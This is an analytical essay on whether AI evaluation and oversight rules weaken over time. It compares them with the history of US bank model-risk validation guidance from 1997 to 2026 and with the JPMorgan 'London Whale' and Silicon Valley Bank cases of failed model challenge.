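# Whether AI oversight rules weaken over time as US bank model-risk supervision did

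## Model validation, effective challenge and the ways a rule can weaken

AI oversight rules are the laws, agency standards and company promises under which developers test their AI models, let outsiders test them, or report the results. Each of these duties is an evaluation obligation. Most are only a few years old, so there is little record of how they change over time. The record is longer in US banking, where regulators have pressed banks for more than two decades to test the mathematical models behind their lending and trading, and to give the testing to people who did not build the models. They stated this expectation most fully in the 2011 guidance. In April 2026 they replaced it with the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is shorter, sets no enforceable standards and leaves out generative AI. The question is whether rules on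 testing AI will weaken in the same way.

Little in the bank method depends on banking. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats it as a general discipline for any institution that delegates important decisions to models and has to bear the consequences of their errors. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) sees the governance of the most advanced AI as roughly where bank regulation was before the 2008 crisis, because people who discover a risk do not necessarily act on it, and reviewers who assess models one at a time miss risks that build up across an industry. Mehta's remedy borrows from bank capital rules, but independent testing was also meant to close the gap between finding a fault and acting on it. The comparison is weaker on incentives, because a bank whose model fails loses its own money, at least at first, and so has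 a private reason to test, while much of the harm from a faulty AI model may fall on people outside the company that built it.

### What a bank model is and how a bank checks it

Bank regulators define a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates. For example, a bank might use a model to estimate the chance that an applicant for a car loan will stop paying, based on the applicant's income, debts and repayment record. A loan officer receives the estimate as a score. The bank turns away applicants below a cut-off and prices the other loans by score. *Model Governance*, a 2005 FDIC article on how examiners review models, explained that such scores also feed into the reserves a bank holds against bad loans. An error in the model can therefore affect who gets a loan, what they pay and how much the bank holds in reserve.

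Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. For example, the car-loan formula may contain an error, or it may be sound for car loans but be applied to small businesses.

Validation means testing whether a model works as intended, where it fails, and whether it suits its use. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, its version of the 2011 guidance, describes this work in some detail. A validator first checks whether the model's theory makes sense and whether the borrowers in the data resemble the bank's current customers. The validator also changes the inputs slightly to see how the results move. If a small change in income triples the estimated chance of default, the model is probably unstable. The validator then benchmarks the model by running the same applicants through another one, perhaps from an outside vendor. A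 mismatch calls for an inquiry but doesn't by itself show that the model is wrong, since the benchmark is only another prediction. A close match is less reassuring than it seems, because two models built on data from the same good years can miss the same risks.

Then the validator compares forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose the model gave each of 2,000 borrowers a 3 percent chance of default, which amounts to a forecast of 60 defaults. If borrowers default independently of one another, the count has about a 95 percent chance of falling between roughly 45 and 75. A count of 120 means that the bank mispriced its loans, either because the estimates were too low or because defaults were not independent, as happens in a recession when many people lose their jobs at once.

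Validation continues after launch, with a review of each model at least once a year under the 2011 guidance. Validators also look at overrides, cases where loan officers ignore the model's score. If the officers keep doing better than the model, the model needs rebuilding.

The FDIC reasoned that people who use a model every day rarely challenge an output that favors them. Validation independence therefore means that the people who validate a model did not build it and gain nothing from its approval. Separate departments help, but the FDIC wanted examiners to judge independence by what validators did. It let developers carry out some of the tests as long as an independent party reviewed that work critically.

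Independent review achieves little if the bank ignores it. The regulators' broader standard was effective challenge, meaning critical review by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Influence is the hardest to fake, because it leaves a record of models that the bank altered, restricted or rejected after a validator objected. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank was to keep a model with significant deficiencies out of use, or run it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them.

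### Examiners and the four legal forms

Three federal agencies supervise US banks, and a bank's charter determines which one takes the lead (Perkins 2020, *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators*). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with national charters. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises state-chartered banks that belong to its system, and the parent companies of all banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises the remaining state-chartered banks. The agencies conduct a full on-site examination of each bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for some smaller banks.

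Examiners study a bank's risks and how well the bank manages them, and they require it to correct what it manages badly, but they do not run the bank, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Banking Resources*. "Examiners do not validate bank models," the FDIC wrote in 2005. Instead, they review the bank's own testing. They choose some important models, read the validators' reports, check the validators' qualifications and find out what managers did about the findings. If something needs fixing, they can issue a supervisory criticism, such as a "matter requiring attention". An AI regulator with too few staff to test every model itself would probably adopt a similar approach.

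How hard an examiner can press a firm depends on the legal form of the rule. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. A regulation is a rule that an agency makes under a statute, and it binds firms. Supervisory guidance is an agency's published statement of what it expects, and it does not bind them. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) confirms that examiners will not criticize a bank merely for "non-compliance" with guidance. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a firm can drop.

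Comparable standards can be easier or harder to revise depending on their legal form. A US statute lets the agencies act against "unsafe or unsound" banking practices, but Congress did not define the phrase in it, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC defined it by regulation, effective 2 November according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join that rulemaking and adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). The Federal Reserve can therefore revise its version by issuing a new document, while the other two agencies would normally have to publish a proposal and take public comments first.

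Capital regulations explicitly require some large banks to validate models, but the wider expectation that banks validate models of every kind has only ever been guidance.

The newest American example for AI is a voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. These subjects are close to those of the bank guidance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

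### Six ways to weaken a rule

Suppose a country requires every developer of a large AI model to have an outside laboratory test it before release. The legislature can repeal the requirement or narrow it, for example by raising the size at which a model counts as large. It can delay the start date, which leaves the wording unchanged but allows untested models to go on sale in the meantime. It can also weaken the rule by changing "must" to "should" or abolishing the fine. These deliberate changes are all forms of rollback.

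A rule can also weaken without any change to its text. One way is non-enforcement, as when the regulator stops inspecting. Another is drift, in which changes in the technology or its use reduce the protection the rule provides. For example, developers may switch to many small models that work together, none of them large enough to fall under the rule.

The idea of drift comes from research on the welfare state. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) asked why Americans had lost protection against economic risks although most social programs had survived. One of his cases is a 1974 law on employee benefits. A clause that hardly anyone noticed exempted health plans that employers financed directly from state regulation. Employers rushed to set up such plans. After that, they only had to keep Congress from revising the law, which they did fairly easily.

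Hacker warned that some gaps of this kind are the result of inadvertent drift. The useful evidence of intent is an update that somebody proposed and somebody else blocked.

*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) sorts gradual change into four types. Displacement replaces old rules with new ones. Layering adds new rules beside the old ones, such as an exemption or a voluntary alternative that can weaken the original. Drift is the neglect of rules as conditions change. Conversion puts an unchanged rule to new purposes by exploiting its ambiguities. Non-enforcement is not a separate type, but Mahoney and Thelen treat enforcement as something that can weaken or strengthen over time. The US agency against job discrimination began in 1964 as a deliberately weak compromise, but its officials, civil rights groups and the courts turned it into part of one of the strongest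 affirmative action regimes in the world.

Hacker's scheme, like Mahoney and Thelen's, is meant to predict which kind of change a policy will undergo, based on how much discretion it allows and how easily opponents can block formal change. The two schemes differ on cases like bank guidance, which gives examiners plenty of discretion and which agency heads can rewrite without Congress. Hacker's predicts open revision, while Mahoney and Thelen's predicts conversion, in which the text stays the same but is applied differently. The replacement of the guidance in 2026 seems to fit Hacker's prediction better, though the way it was applied may have changed first.

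Drift is harder to establish, and papers disagree about whether the 2011 guidance was open to it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that this style of oversight assumes a validated model will behave stably between periodic reviews. If so, the same annual review would protect less once banks used systems whose behavior shifts from week to week. But the guidance also called for continuous monitoring and for fresh validation after material changes, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* lists that monitoring as one of the guidance's pillars. The claim of drift therefore holds only where banks relied on the periodic review alone, and testing it requires evidence of what banks did as well as the wording of the guidance.

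### Erosion or correction

Regulators may narrow a rule because it was poorly targeted. In 2005 the FDIC accepted that a simple spreadsheet might need little more than a short procedure, a password and an occasional audit. Its version of the 2011 guidance generally left out banks with less than $1 billion in assets. These limits match effort to risk, so they do not count as weakening.

The August 2026 regulation is a harder case. It defines unsafe practices and also restricts when OCC and FDIC examiners may issue a matter requiring attention. Unless the bank has broken a law, the practice must depart from prudent standards and must also have caused material financial harm, or be reasonably expected to cause such harm or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. Lesser faults become "supervisory observations", which the bank can decide whether to act on. According to the OCC's *Unsafe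 or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. If examiners had been focusing on paperwork while serious risks grew, the change corrects that mistake. But a bank that ignores its model validators has a process failure long before it has a loss. When the agencies proposed the earlier rule on guidance in 2020, they rejected a request to limit such criticisms to violations and demonstrably unsafe practices, arguing that catching deficient practices early saves banks money and protects the public.

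We could settle the question by counting the criticisms that the new standard would have excluded and checking what later happened at those banks. More generally, a cut looks like correction when those who made it can point to cases where the duty was expensive and uncovered no problems. It looks like erosion when the hazard remains, no other safeguard has replaced the duty, and the cut applies to the riskiest users. Motive is a poor guide, because a bank that lobbies for relief may be right.

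### The five dimensions

Bank guidance, a European statute and a company's safety promise have little in common as legal texts, but we can compare them by asking five questions: who is covered, what is tested and how often, who tests, who can stop use, and what happens if someone doesn't comply. The example below fills in the details of the invented AI rule and shows it before and after an amendment, which is also invented.

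| Dimension | Original rule | After the amendment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that cost over $50 million to train | Developers of models that cost over $200 million to train | Weaker |
| What is tested and how often | Misuse for hacking, before release and every year | Misuse for hacking and for biological weapons, before release only | Mixed |
| Who tests | An outside laboratory with no stake in the result | The developer's own staff, from a separate department | Weaker |
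| Who can stop use | The laboratory, until the developer fixes the fault | The chief executive, after reading the report | Weaker |
| What follows from non-compliance | A fine of up to 2 percent of revenue | The same fine | Unchanged |

A government could truthfully say that this amendment introduces the country's first test for biological misuse. But the column shouldn't be added up, because the rows depend on one another. Bank regulators have long accepted in-house validators, so moving the tests inside the company would not necessarily defeat the rule, but doing that and also removing the testers' power to stop a release probably would. The fine remains, but it now applies only to a failure to test, so a chief executive who reads a damning report can release the model anyway without breaking any rule.

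The table scores only the text of a rule. Non-enforcement and drift can weaken a rule without any change to its text, so each dimension needs a second score for practice: how many models the rule reaches this year, how many tests took place, and how often a tester stopped something.

### What would count against the claim

The claim that oversight erodes could be wrong in several ways, each of which would leave evidence. A rule might keep its scores through an economic boom and a change of government. Regulators might apply an unchanged text more strictly over time, as happened with job discrimination law. The cuts might remove only duties that had never helped anyone catch a problem. Or banks might keep validating their models as before without the old guidance, so that the protection remained even though the rule had weakened.

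Hacker was arguing against the political scientist Paul Pierson, who held that established social programs resist cuts because the losses fall on organized groups while the gains spread thinly over everyone else. Testing rules reverse that pattern, because a few companies bear the cost and the public hardly notices a harm that never happened. Pierson's logic therefore suggests that testing rules are easier to cut than pensions. Hacker adds that policies last longer when they give rise to large organizations that were expensive to set up, when organized groups benefit from them, and when people have built long-term plans around them. Validation departments and testing laboratories might come to provide this kind of support. If rules with such support weakened as fast as rules without it, this explanation would be wrong even though the rules had weakened.

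The bank case attracts attention because its rule weakened, so it cannot show by itself that oversight rules generally weaken. That would require evidence from other rules that came under similar pressure, including any that did not weaken.

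## How US bank regulators built independent validation, 1997 to 2017

In 1997 the OCC told national banks that other lenders had found independent validation useful. By 2017 all three federal banking agencies expected it from the banks they supervised, except most of the smallest ones under the FDIC. Regulators built this expectation through a handful of documents, each with a wider reach than the one before, though not every change made the expectation stricter.

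### Credit scores in 1997

The OCC began with one kind of model, issuing *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) after its examiners found, over several months, that some banks were misusing the scores. Some banks applied a model to products or regions it wasn't designed for. Others had staff who could not monitor the model, or loan officers who overrode it too often. The OCC told managers to validate their models regularly and to act when performance got worse. Banks that bought a model were to do at least the checks its vendor recommended. The OCC's only comment on independence was that users "have also benefited from" independent validations, or from having their audit, credit review or risk staff evaluate the process.

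An OCC example suggests why the developer's opinion isn't enough. Suppose a model's developers found 60 good borrowers for every bad one at a score of 200, and the bank later finds only 30. If the odds worsen in the same way at every score, the model still ranks borrowers in the right order, which developers often asserted was enough to make a model valid. But the share of bad loans at that score has roughly doubled, from 1.6 to 3.2 percent, so the bank can lose money on a model its developers call a success.

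The OCC also worried that banks had used models for small business loans only in prosperous years, and it wanted banks to retest the models in a downturn. The bulletin lasted longer than the broader one that followed it. Regulators withdrew it only in April 2026, according to a list by the consulting firm Protiviti (2026).

### The 2000 bulletin

*Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis* (Brown, McGourty and Schuermann, 2015) dates the first independent validation units inside banks to the mid to late 1990s, before any regulator asked for them in general terms. Banks had more reason to check their models after a 1996 international agreement let them use those models to calculate the capital they had to hold against trading losses. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management failed, partly because of its modeling assumptions. In a typical trade it bought company bonds, bet against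 US government bonds, and assumed a correlation of about 96 percent between the two. On that assumption the position had a monthly volatility of 8.1 percent. At a correlation of 85 percent, the volatility would have been 19.2 percent. The actual correlation had fallen as low as 75 percent in 1992, so a reviewer with six years of data could have found the problem.

Jeffrey Brown, the first of the three authors, was one of the two officials who signed the OCC's *Model Validation* (2000), so their history is partly an insider's account. In that bulletin, the OCC extended its expectations from credit scores to computer-based financial models in general. The bulletin reported several cases in which managers had relied on wrong estimates, or read too much into sound ones, with serious consequences for their banks. It also reported many more cases in which banks had avoided large losses by luck.

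The OCC wanted validators to be "as independent as possible" from the people who built the model. Large banks with several modeling teams could often find reviewers in house. Smaller banks were to make their reviews as independent as was practical. If a small bank lacked the resources for an effective review, its senior managers were to approve every model it used to set prices or check compliance with risk limits.

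Before a model went into live use, the validation unit or an outside reviewer was to document the tests and the reasons for concluding that the model was valid. Internal audit, which checks whether the rest of a bank follows its own policies, was to verify that no model went live without the validation unit's formal approval.

The OCC was just as concerned about changes to models already in use. Banks change their models often, and a change can help someone evade a risk limit or disguise a loss. For example, an interest-rate option is worth more if rates are likely to swing widely, so a trader who holds such options can raise their recorded value without trading, by assuming more volatile rates. Senior managers would rarely notice. The OCC wanted banks to document every change, send it for independent review, and lock the code so that only approved people could alter it. A changed risk model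 later contributed to JPMorgan's 2012 losses.

It also said that vendor models need checking even if they have survived in the market. Banks that validated such models properly often found material errors.

In its closing list of expectations, the OCC qualified its central demand that validation be independent from model construction. It required this only "to the extent feasible" and made senior management responsible for weighing the costs against the benefits. A bank could therefore argue that independence was not feasible, and the managers weighing the costs would also have to pay them. But the OCC also called managing a bank's risks with unvalidated models "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice". That wording echoed the statute under which it could act against banks, which gave examiners a possible legal basis for enforcing the guidance.

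### What the crisis changed

The bulletin was seven years old when the financial crisis began, and it had not stopped banks from relying on bad models. During the boom, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold the pools in slices, with the lowest slices taking the first losses. A slice's value depends on how likely the borrowers are to default together. Banks commonly estimated this with a formula called the Gaussian copula, which treated the correlation between defaults as constant. The method required very precise forecasts. One slice of a subprime mortgage deal covered a range of losses only 0.7 percentage points wide, so a forecasting error of that size could be the difference between no loss and a total loss.

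The formula's faults were already known. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, warned the investment banks that consulted him not to use it for valuation or risk management. He also described a simple check, under which a model is wrong if it needs very different correlations to price different slices of the same pool. In May 2005, after a downgrade of General Motors, traders who had hedged with the formula lost slightly more because of their hedges. Validators with the power to restrict the formula would have had good reason to do so two years before the crisis.

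Brown and colleagues also looked at the models that banks used to estimate how much capital they needed overall. Banks typically set these models so that losses would exceed the estimate in about one year in 2,000. Of 16 institutions that had published such estimates, four later lost at least 1.5 times the estimated amount within a year, while losses at the other twelve stayed within it. Supervisors had not put the models through a standard formal review because they considered them part of each bank's internal planning.

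It is less clear whether the 2000 bulletin was too narrow or whether nobody applied it firmly enough. *Financial Regulation* (2009), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how regulators had overseen risk management at a few large institutions. The office's witness, Orice Williams, told senators that regulators had in some cases "not fully appreciated" how weak the banks' systems were until the crisis tested them, as reported in American Banker's *GAO: Regulators Knew of Risks, But Failed to Act Before Crisis*. This suggests weak application, although the review covered risk management as a whole, not just model validation. Regulators responded by writing broader guidance.

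### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the new text together on 4 April 2011. Neither agency mentioned the financial crisis in its cover letter. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) refers to supervisory and industry experience "over the past several years". In *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011), the OCC replaced its 2000 bulletin but called that bulletin "fully consistent" with the new guidance. The timing suggests that the crisis probably led the agencies to widen the scope, but they attributed the change to accumulated experience.

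The regulators defined models very broadly, including even methods whose inputs are expert opinions, as long as the output is quantitative. If a bank asks loan officers to rate a company's management from 1 to 10 and converts the ratings into a probability of default, it has a model to validate. Banks were to keep an inventory of all their models and to consider the risk from the whole collection, since models that share an assumption can fail together.

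The agencies also considered whether banks would act on the results of testing. Effective challenge, which depends on incentives, competence and influence, was meant to make sure they did. Suppose a validator suspects that a mortgage model understates losses because its data include no period of falling house prices. To be competent, she needs the statistical skill to show how the results change when prices fall, and enough knowledge of mortgage lending to judge whether a fall is plausible.

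A validator's incentives affect whether she will report what she finds. Separation from the developers helps, but the agencies also wanted banks to tie validators' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their work, and to support people who question decisions. Separation won't do much good if a validator's bonus depends on how many models she clears.

Validators' influence determines whether the bank changes the model. The 2011 guidance gave validators explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and called for them to report to someone senior enough to get problems fixed. It also called for internal audit to check the validators, including whether they had the right incentives to report faults.

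The agencies were more flexible about independence than the guidance's reputation suggests. They asked for "a degree of independence" and said that validators should "generally" have no role in developing or using the model. They also said that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", since separate reporting lines are only one way to prevent bias. The 2000 bulletin had similarly qualified independence with a phrase about feasibility. The agencies' flexible wording is the right baseline for comparing the 2026 guidance with its predecessor, because regulators never required strict separation.

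The regulators were firmer about what should follow from a bad result. A bank was to keep a seriously deficient model out of use or under tight constraints, and to reject it outright if its flaws were too deep to fix. Risk-control staff were to have the authority to restrict a model's use. They could also let a model temporarily skip the normal validation steps, subject to safeguards such as a deadline for completing the validation. If a bank lacked the data to validate a new model before using it, it was to tell users and senior managers, and to limit the potential harm in other ways.

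The agencies grouped the validator's checks into three elements: evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring (which includes benchmarking) and outcomes analysis (comparing forecasts with events). The OCC had set out an early version of this scheme in *Model Risk*, a short paper from when the 2000 bulletin was in force. The paper explained that comparing forecasts with events is not enough on its own, because defaults are rare and tend to cluster, which gives the comparison little statistical power.

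Suppose a bank's model estimates that each of its 100 corporate loans has a 0.5 percent chance of default in a year. If the estimate is right and defaults are independent, the bank will see no defaults in about 61 percent of years. If the true chance is 1 percent, it will still see none in about 37 percent of years. A year without defaults is therefore weak evidence that the model is right, so the validator has to rely more on examining the model's logic.

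Banks had to review each model at least once a year to establish whether it was working and whether the existing validation was sufficient. The review could simply confirm earlier work, so the rule did not require a full validation every year. The agencies called it good practice to repeat the full validation "at some fixed interval", but they let banks choose the interval.

The regulators said validation is an especially important check in good times, when loss estimates can become too optimistic and recent data may not include any periods of stress. The OCC had made much the same point about small business loans in 1997. This creates a problem for the rule, because a boom is also when validators have the fewest recent failures to point to when justifying their cost.

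### Stress tests and the FDIC

Stress tests soon made the guidance more important. In a stress test, a bank estimates its losses and income under a hypothetical recession, and the result helps determine how much capital it needs. The Federal Reserve ran the first one in 2009 and began an annual program for the largest banks in 2011. By 2015, every bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to run stress tests at least once a year, and those in the Federal Reserve's program, which had more than $50 billion, also had to design their own scenarios.

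The forms for the largest banks had more than 200 lines that called for a modeled figure. Brown and colleagues reported that a bank commonly built 50 to 150 models for this purpose alone, and that each took four to eight weeks to validate. At that rate, one team validating one model at a time would need 12 to 23 years to finish 150 models. The Federal Reserve made model risk management a key part of its review, so a bank with poor validation now risked more than an examiner's comment. But *Model validators squeezed by stress test deadlines*, an article in the trade magazine Risk.net, reported that the same program's strict deadlines kept banks from validating their scenario models properly.

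The Federal Reserve used its own models to judge the banks' results, and an error in one could affect most of the banking system at once. In 2012 it set up a council of academics to advise it on validating these models.

The FDIC was the last of the agencies to adopt the guidance, in a letter of 7 June 2017 titled *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It said that many of its banks had come to rely more on models and that it wanted expectations to be consistent across the agencies. The guidance applied to banks that had reported at least $1 billion in total assets in four consecutive regulatory reports, and to smaller banks only if their use of models was significant, complex or especially risky. The Federal Reserve and the OCC had set no dollar threshold but had asked less of banks with few or simple models. According to Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz (2017), in *Is Your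 Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?*, the change was smaller than it looked because the FDIC had already been applying the guidance to its larger and more complex banks.

### How validation teams grew

Before the crisis, a large bank might have had "a handful of validators", and traders often controlled the models they used, according to *The beginning of the end for footloose modelling*, a Risk.net editorial written eight years after the crisis. By then, the editorial reported, model risk teams had grown tenfold, and some large banks that had once validated up to 100 models a year were validating close to 300. Brown and colleagues saw these teams approaching the size of the groups that built the models. In their informal survey of about two dozen large banks, roughly half of the heads of model risk reported directly to the chief risk officer, which put them at the same level as the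 heads of credit and market risk.

Validation teams kept growing but never caught up with the work. In a 2024 survey by the industry association RMA, the largest banks, with more than $250 billion in assets, had an average of 115 people validating models and thought they needed 18 more. American Banker's *Talent gap poses challenge as banks seek to validate their models* reported on an earlier survey of 62 banks, in which some had as many as 800 models and more than seven in ten respondents called the shortage of talent a challenge. In a 2026 survey by ProSight, RMA's successor, banks of all sizes still said they were short of staff.

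These figures come from consultants, trade journalists and the banks themselves, and no single series runs from 2000 to the present. They all show change in the same direction, and the change is too large to be explained by differences in who answered each survey. They are weaker evidence that validators had influence, because a large department can still be overruled every time. A count of the models that banks changed or rejected after a validator objected would settle the matter. The Risk.net editorial also described banks that tried to avoid validation by defining a model as something else, or by building a "super model" that generated many others and putting only that one through validation.

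By 2017, many people had a stake in the guidance. Brown had moved from the OCC to the consulting firm Oliver Wyman. Mark Levonian, who signed the OCC's 2011 cover letter, had moved to Promontory, another consulting firm, which had its own lead expert on model risk. Together with the banks' validation departments, the consultants look like the kind of organized support that Hacker thought makes a policy last.

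### Scoring the two texts

| Dimension | 2000 bulletin | 2011 guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | National banks of every size | National banks, and the state banks and holding companies under the Federal Reserve | Stronger |
| What is tested and how often | Inputs, calculations and reports before launch, then changes and results, with no fixed interval | The same, with a review at least once a year and attention to models as a group | Stronger |
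| Who tests | People "as independent as possible" from the builders | People who generally neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the result; developers may do some tests under independent review | Somewhat stronger |
| Who can stop use | The validation unit, by refusing approval before launch | Risk-control staff, before or after launch, with temporary exceptions | Mixed |
| What follows from non-compliance | No stated penalty, but a warning that relying on unvalidated models may be unsafe and unsound | No stated penalty and no such warning | Slightly weaker |

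The fourth row is mixed. The 2000 bulletin had a simpler rule, that a model could not go live without approval. The 2011 guidance allowed more ways to use a model before validation was complete, but it also gave control staff power over models already in use, which the 2000 bulletin had barely addressed.

On the last dimension, the agencies dropped the only phrase that tied validation to the statute, yet banks hired validators much faster than they ever had under the 2000 bulletin. Much of the pressure to hire must have come from examiners and the annual stress tests, since neither the bulletin nor the later guidance carried a penalty, and the guidance's legal force came into dispute from 2017. A regulator could therefore relax much of that pressure without changing the guidance.

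## Two banks where challenge failed: JPMorgan in 2012 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

A bank can also defeat the purpose of the guidance without any change to the guidance's text. This happened at JPMorgan Chase in January 2012, nine months after regulators issued the 2011 guidance, and at Silicon Valley Bank in April 2022. Each bank had exceeded one of its own risk limits and then changed the model that measured the risk, which lowered the reported figure without reducing the risk.

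### Why JPMorgan's traders wanted a new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) managed the bank's own investments. It held the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a set of contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank intended the portfolio to make money in a credit crisis, when its loans would be losing money. The portfolio made a profit every year from 2007 to 2011, about $2 billion in total, according to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), which presents the early results of the bank's internal inquiry. The inquiry concluded that this record may have led managers to watch the CIO less closely than the businesses that served clients.

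In late 2011, senior managers told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. Closing positions was the obvious way to do this, but the traders instead added new ones meant to offset the old. The portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of December to $157 billion at the end of March, according to a summary among the exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The CIO also expected changes to its models to lower the figure. A December email estimated that changing three models would cut risk-weighted assets by $7 billion, although the model at the center of the later scandal accounted for only $0.5 billion of that.

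That model calculated value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on 95 out of 100 trading days. The CIO developed the new version between August and November 2011 for a legitimate purpose, to prepare for stricter international capital rules. The need for it became more urgent by January, because the growing credit portfolio had pushed the whole bank's VaR over its limit of $125 million. Under JPMorgan's policy, a unit over its limit had to start cutting its exposure immediately unless those responsible for the limit granted an exception. When asked to raise the limit temporarily, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, replied "I approve." Senior managers raised it because they expected the new model to bring VaR down.

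According to an internal email, the new model would reduce the CIO's VaR by 44 percent, to $57 million, based on its positions on 18 January. That implies an old figure of about $102 million. A later email, using positions from 26 January, put the VaR at about $76 million instead of more than $115 million, about a third lower. Its author expected the CIO's "limit issues" to end the following Monday.

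The breaches ended when JPMorgan switched to the new model for its 27 January figures. It reported a firm-wide VaR of $108 million, $53 million less than the day before. Without that drop, the bank would have been about $36 million over its $125 million limit.

### What the reviewers found and what they missed

JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was independent of the CIO, examined the new model between November and January. In a draft of its review, the group noted that staff calculated VaR by hand in spreadsheets, which made the process "error prone, and not easily scalable". The reviewers also told the CIO to re-examine the quality of its data, especially for days when dealers' prices differed widely from those of JPMorgan's investment bank. In the same email chain, the CIO was told to "please go ahead" with the new method. The reviewers had found a serious weakness but made it an action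 item for later and let the model go into use.

The reviewers were also under pressure. On 23 January, the trader who supervised the model's developer told him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the final report of JPMorgan's task force, which found some evidence that this pressure led the reviewers to hurry.

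The spreadsheets contained an arithmetic error. To estimate how much the market moved, the developer meant to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved every change it affected and made the market look half as volatile. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, for example, the spreadsheet gave a change of 4.8 percent (10/210) instead of 9.5 percent (10/105).

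This error can't account for the whole fall in reported risk. JPMorgan expected even a correctly built version of the model to produce a lower VaR than the old one. If the error had halved the entire $57 million estimate, the correct figure would have been $114 million, higher than the old model's $102 million. Either the error affected only part of the calculation, or the bank was wrong to expect a lower figure.

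A reviewer could have found the mistake by recalculating a single row by hand. But the group mostly examined the model's theory and the test results that the CIO had submitted, and left the CIO to run the old and new models side by side. That division of labor did not in itself breach the 2011 guidance. The reviewers erred by assuming that the CIO had systems as reliable as those in JPMorgan's client businesses, even though they had seen the spreadsheets.

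### Which condition was missing

Effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence, and influence was the most clearly missing. The Model Review Group could have withheld its approval, but its objections led to no changes before the model went live, and the traders' impatience apparently sped up the review. The group's competence was mixed, since it recognized that the spreadsheets were dangerous but didn't test them. The reviewers had no obvious stake in a low VaR, but the developer worked for a trader who wanted one. The CIO's own risk managers were short of resources and, in JPMorgan Chase's judgment, "not forceful in challenging" the traders.

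The portfolio eventually lost about $6 billion. A better review probably would not have prevented the whole loss. The CIO had been over another limit, on its sensitivity to the price of credit risk, since mid-January, and someone wrote in an email, later published as an exhibit by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, that they had "no memory of this limit". People who ignored that breach might also have ignored a breach of the VaR limit. Still, if the bank had kept the old model, senior managers would probably have had to keep approving exceptions to the VaR limit while the portfolio tripled in size, and one of them might have asked why it was growing.

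The bank's examiners were also slow. In mid-April 2012, after newspapers had reported on the trades, an internal OCC email described the issue as "considered closed". The next weekly summary showed that the CIO had exceeded its $1 billion stress limit for the second week in a row. By May the bank was reporting losses of roughly $1.6 billion to the OCC. OCC staff also recalled an earlier dispute in which Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, had "sternly" discussed their conclusions with an examiner for 45 minutes.

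In early May, JPMorgan found the errors and returned to the old model. It then required the Model Review Group to analyze results independently and check the systems a model runs on, and it set up a team to watch how staff used models after approval. These reforms strengthened the reviewers without any change to the 2011 guidance. The bank also took back about two years' pay from each of the London managers responsible. It described the losses as "an isolated failure".

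### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. Most of these deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. While interest rates were low, the bank put much of the money into long-term securities. When rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value, and customers began taking their deposits out.

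Banks estimate this kind of risk by calculating how much a rise in interest rates would reduce the value of their assets minus their debts. The result depends heavily on how long customers will keep their money there. A deposit that pays little interest becomes more valuable to the bank as market rates rise, because replacing it would cost more, but only for as long as the customer stays.

Suppose a bank has $100 million of securities, funded by $90 million of deposits and $10 million of its own capital. The securities have a duration of five years, so they lose about 5 percent of their value, or $5 million, when rates rise by one percentage point. If the bank assumes that its deposits have a duration of one year, they offset $0.9 million of that loss. The measured loss is then $4.1 million, or 41 percent of capital. If it assumes four years, the deposits offset $3.6 million, and the measured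 loss is $1.4 million, or 14 percent of capital. Changing the assumption brings the bank within a 20 percent limit, even though its securities and customers are the same.

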